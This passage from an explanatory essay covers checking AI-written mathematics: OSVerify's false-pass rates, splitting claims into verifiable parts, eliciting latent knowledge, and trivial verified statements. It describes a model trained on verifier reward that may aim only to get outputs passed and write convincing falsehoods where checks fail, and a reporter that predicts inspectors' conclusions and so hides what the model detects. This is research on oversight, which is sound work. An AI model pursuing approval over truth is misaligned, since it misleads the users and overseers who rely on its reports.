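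The validator was trained on proposed errors in solutions to problems with reference answers. Every proposed error in a correct solution was labelled harmless. For an incorrect solution, a copy of the validator with access to the reference answer judged each proposed error five times, and the error was labelled serious if the copy judged it serious at least three times.

They then allowed a verifier to reject at most 5 per cent of correct solutions, and measured how many incorrect ones it caught. The table gives the resulting false-pass rates with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model. "Voting" means asking the model for several verdicts on the whole solution.

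| Test problems | Voting | OSVerify, untrained | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| H2V | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Training cut false passes by about two thirds on the competition problems, although the results there without training varied a lot between trials. It cut them by only about a tenth on the research problems, which were not in the training data. A user who expected the 10 per cent rate from competition problems to hold for research problems would have underestimated false passes almost fourfold.

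Filtering may still save experts a lot of work. Suppose 5 per cent of candidate solutions to a set of research problems are correct. An expert would have to read an average of 20 candidates for each correct one, but only between eight and nine after filtering at the trained verifier's rates on FirstProof-Eval. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for this purpose, so it prioritises keeping correct solutions and leaves people to find the incorrect ones that pass.

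Such tests use problems that someone has already solved. Applying the results to problems that no expert can solve assumes that nothing important changes beyond the hardest problems with known answers. Testing at several levels of difficulty would show whether errors rise gradually or suddenly, but only up to the hardest level that anyone can grade.

Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a sound verifier with a faithful specification passes its output. On tasks the verifier can check, a model that aims to give true answers behaves the same as one that aims to get its answers passed, so both earn the same reward. They differ only when someone asks for an output the verifier can't check, because the second model might then write whatever is likely to convince the reader.

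Some proofs convince reviewers but are still wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired once. ChatGPT and Codex then reviewed it three more times and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify later found an error that broke the proof. The error could have been an ordinary mistake, so the case doesn't show that the model had learned to produce convincing proofs whether or not they were correct.

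### Splitting a claim into parts

Another approach is to separate the part of a claim that a verifier can check from the part it can't. For example, an AI system might claim that a bridge can safely carry a 40-tonne lorry. This claim combines a calculation, "if the steel is as strong as the drawings state, the bridge can safely carry the lorry", with the premise that the steel is that strong. A verifier can check the calculation, and an engineer can test the steel.

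Mathematicians can do the same with theorems that rely on other unproved results. One October manuscript claims that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. A Lean proof could establish that the conclusion follows from those two results, so that reviewers would only have to check the results themselves.

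If two results each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is at least 80 per cent, however their errors are related. The minimum is the same for twenty premises all being true if each has a 99 per cent chance. Splitting a claim into many parts therefore helps only if people can check each part much more reliably than the whole.

Errors also spread through shared premises. The sign error, for example, invalidated a construction in two other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. That result has a Lean proof, but if it had been false, any papers that relied on it could also have been wrong.

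An output can also be wrong even if each of its parts is acceptable alone. For example, clause 4 of a contract might contradict clause 900. OSVerify's proposer examines the whole solution as well as smaller and smaller pieces of it, because some faults lie in the overall argument. Debate also splits claims into parts, but it relies on an opponent to pick out the faulty one.

### Asking a model what it knows

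The sixth claim about the bridge was that the system had found no sign of another defect. Suppose the system analyses vibration data, and its internal calculations contain a pattern that reliably indicates a hidden crack. The council would want that information, even if no inspector could confirm it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting such information out of a system *eliciting latent knowledge*.

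A developer might add a component, which they call a *reporter*, that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "is there a crack?". She trains it on bridges that engineers have already inspected. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- One answers according to what the model's internal state indicates about the bridge.
- The other predicts what the engineers would conclude from an inspection.

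Suppose a model is trained to report cracks, using labels from engineers' inspections. It could become a reporter that states which cracks it has detected, or one that predicts what the engineers will conclude. The two give the same answer when the engineers are right, but only the first reports a crack too deep for an inspection to reveal. Because every label comes from an inspection, both reporters fit the training data equally well if the labels are correct. If some labels are wrong, training favours the second reporter, since it reproduces the engineers' mistakes.

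Training many reporters and applying the unanimous rule would not solve this. If the reporters included both kinds, they would disagree about hidden cracks, where the council most needs an answer. If they all predicted the engineers' conclusions, they would agree on the wrong answer about those cracks.

Developers can try to favour the first kind of reporter, for example by preferring simpler reporters or requiring consistent answers to related questions. Whether this works depends on how the model stores its information. For each of several such strategies, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a situation in which it could fail. These worst cases rule out a modal guarantee for any of the strategies, but they don't show that the strategies usually fail.

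Researchers can still collect evidence by hiding information from the people who write the labels. They might build test bridges with cracks the inspectors can't detect, train the reporter on the inspectors' conclusions, and see whether it reports the cracks. If it does, that would support trusting it on similar cracks, but would be weaker evidence about defects the researchers could not have planted or recognised.

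### True statements that nobody needs

Even with a perfect verifier, someone still has to decide which outputs are worth having. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an equation that a computer verified instantly. The equation combines π, the golden ratio and the zeta function, but it amounts only to 1 + 1 = 2.

One mathematical model has two sets of statements. The larger set, F, contains everything that a proof checker would accept. The smaller set, H, contains the valuable statements in F. An AI system can use the checker to test whether a statement is in F, but it can learn about H only from the literature, which gradually reveals some of the valuable statements. The system tries to produce valuable statements that the literature has not yet recorded.

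With the checker, the system can work through all of F and so eventually produce every unrecorded valuable statement without asserting anything false. Li and colleagues prove that no system can always do this without the checker. But the checker accepts both the valuable and the trivial statements in F, so it doesn't help the system tell them apart.

Their main result concerns the price of finding unrecorded value. Let α be the share of valuable statements that the literature eventually records. In the worst case they study, the largest share of valuable statements that a system can produce is

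- α/2 if it produces only finitely many trivial statements,
- 1 − α/2 if it may produce infinitely many.

If the literature records 40 per cent of the valuable statements, these limits are 20 per cent and 80 per cent. In both cases the system loses half of the recorded statements because they may appear in the literature first.

The difference is large because several accounts of what is valuable can fit the same literature. A system that produces only statements that are valuable on every account misses those that are valuable on just one. If it tries those too, it will sometimes produce something trivial, but the number of trivial statements among the first N outputs need be no more than about √N, or 1,000 in the first million.

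Li and colleagues prove these limits for a specially constructed family of possibilities and for a system's long-run output, so the limits don't predict how much trivia a real system will generate in a given year. They also show that, in a more structured model of mathematics, a system can find the valuable statements without producing any trivia.

OpenAI's Lean proofs have the same problem on a small scale, since Lean accepts a correct step whether or not it is useful. Aryal found that 40 per cent of these proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of the proofs in Lean's main library.

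People also had to judge the value of the October results. Only seven of the 30 manuscripts that Buzzard looked at seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Some of the value may lie in methods that nobody noticed at first. Xie reports using a lemma from a manuscript about three-layer logic circuits to prove a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers. A Lean proof of the lemma would show that it is correct but not how useful it is.
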